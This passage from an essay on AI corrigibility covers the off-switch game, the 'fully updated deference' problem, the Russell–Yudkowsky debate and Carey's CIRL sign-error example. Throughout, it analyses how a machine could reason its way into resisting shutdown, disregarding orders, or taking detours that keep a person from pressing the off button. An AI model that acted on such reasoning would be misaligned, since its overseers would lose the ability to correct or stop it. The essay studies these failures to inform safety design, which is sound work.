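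Uncertainty that no data can remove does not by itself keep a machine deferring to a person, even though it persists however capable the machine becomes. Deferring is worthwhile only if the machine's model of her rationality makes her decisions a good guide to her values, and the machine can't establish from her decisions that they are.

### Fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention another limitation. In their game, the machine can learn about its objective only from the person's use of the switch. If it had other sources of information, it might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needed to know, and then decide for itself.

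The essay *updated deference* develops this into a general objection, called the problem of fully updated deference. Suppose a machine has three equally likely theories of what people want. Acting on the true theory is worth 100 and acting on either of the others is worth nothing, so acting on one now is worth 33 on average. If people know what they want but are less capable than the machine, shutting down and leaving things to them might be worth 60. The machine prefers that to acting now, but it could also avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which theory is right, and then act, which might be worth 95.

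We could try to prevent this by making the machine believe that people's behaviour is no evidence of which theory is right. But then it would have less reason to expect people to act well according to the true theory if it shuts down. Even if people's actions were fairly good on every remaining theory, a more capable machine could probably find actions that were better on all of them. And if no observation could show which theory was right, the machine would average over the remaining theories and act on the result as if it were a fixed objective. A machine that foresaw this would have a reason to resist shutdown from the start.

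Suppose the pantry is sure that its owner loves cake and is unsure only whether she prefers chocolate or lemon. Until it finds out, it has a reason to ask her. Once she says chocolate, it expects to learn nothing more from her. If she then told it to stop buying cake, it would treat the instruction as a mistake.

Astral Codex Ten's blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes an exchange about this between Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Russell objected that the machine could become certain of something false only if its designers had given the truth a probability of zero. Otherwise it would keep asking permission and acting cautiously. It would even ask before observing people, since they might want to stop it, unless observing them was guaranteed to be harmless.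 Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops exploring when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He thought that for any learning rule anyone can currently state, the average of the remaining possibilities would be far from what people value.

Russell also argued that designers make progress when they specify a way to learn values instead of the values themselves, just as an algorithm for square roots is better than guessing the answer. Yudkowsky agreed that the learning rule is probably much simpler than the values. But he said that a machine with the wrong rule would resist attempts to correct the rule, just as a machine with a fixed objective would resist attempts to change the objective.

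Astral Codex Ten concludes that the dispute depends on whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of people's values that nobody can correct. The results on behaviour suggest that it could, even if its designers gave the truth a probability above zero. If the true pair starts at 1 per cent and a rival that predicts the same data starts at 99 per cent, the data leave those probabilities unchanged. The machine then acts mostly on the rival without being certain of anything false. Evidence other than the person's behaviour might still separate the two, if the machine's model treated that evidence as relevant.

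Russell's best reply may be that the model needn't be exactly right. If the machine pursued a slightly wrong objective that still gave people 99.9 per cent of what they could have had, they would probably be much better off than through their own efforts. This is a strong reply if the designers know that people would lose so little. But the woman at the airport could have had 0.19 per day and got −1, because of an error that was harmless when the system could only book trips.

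*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a case where the machine's model of human reward may contain a sign error. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch paper. A safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is worth 2 or −50 with equal chance. There is a 10 per cent chance that the machine has the sign error and values the risky action at 2 or 54. If it does, it takes the risky action whatever the person says, even when ordered to shut down. The person then loses 50 in 5 per cent of cases, or 2.5 on average, which is more than they could gain in the other cases. More orders don't help, because the machine interprets all of them with the same faulty model.

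Carey would rather rely on one small, verified piece of code that shuts the machine down on command than on every part of its model being right. With such code, the person can order the safe action and press the shutdown button if the machine disobeys, for an average payoff of 0.9. The code no longer protects her if the machine can take a detour on which she never gets a chance to press the button. In that version of the game, the faulty machine takes the detour, and she again loses 50 in 5 per cent of cases. A more capable machine would probably find more such detours.
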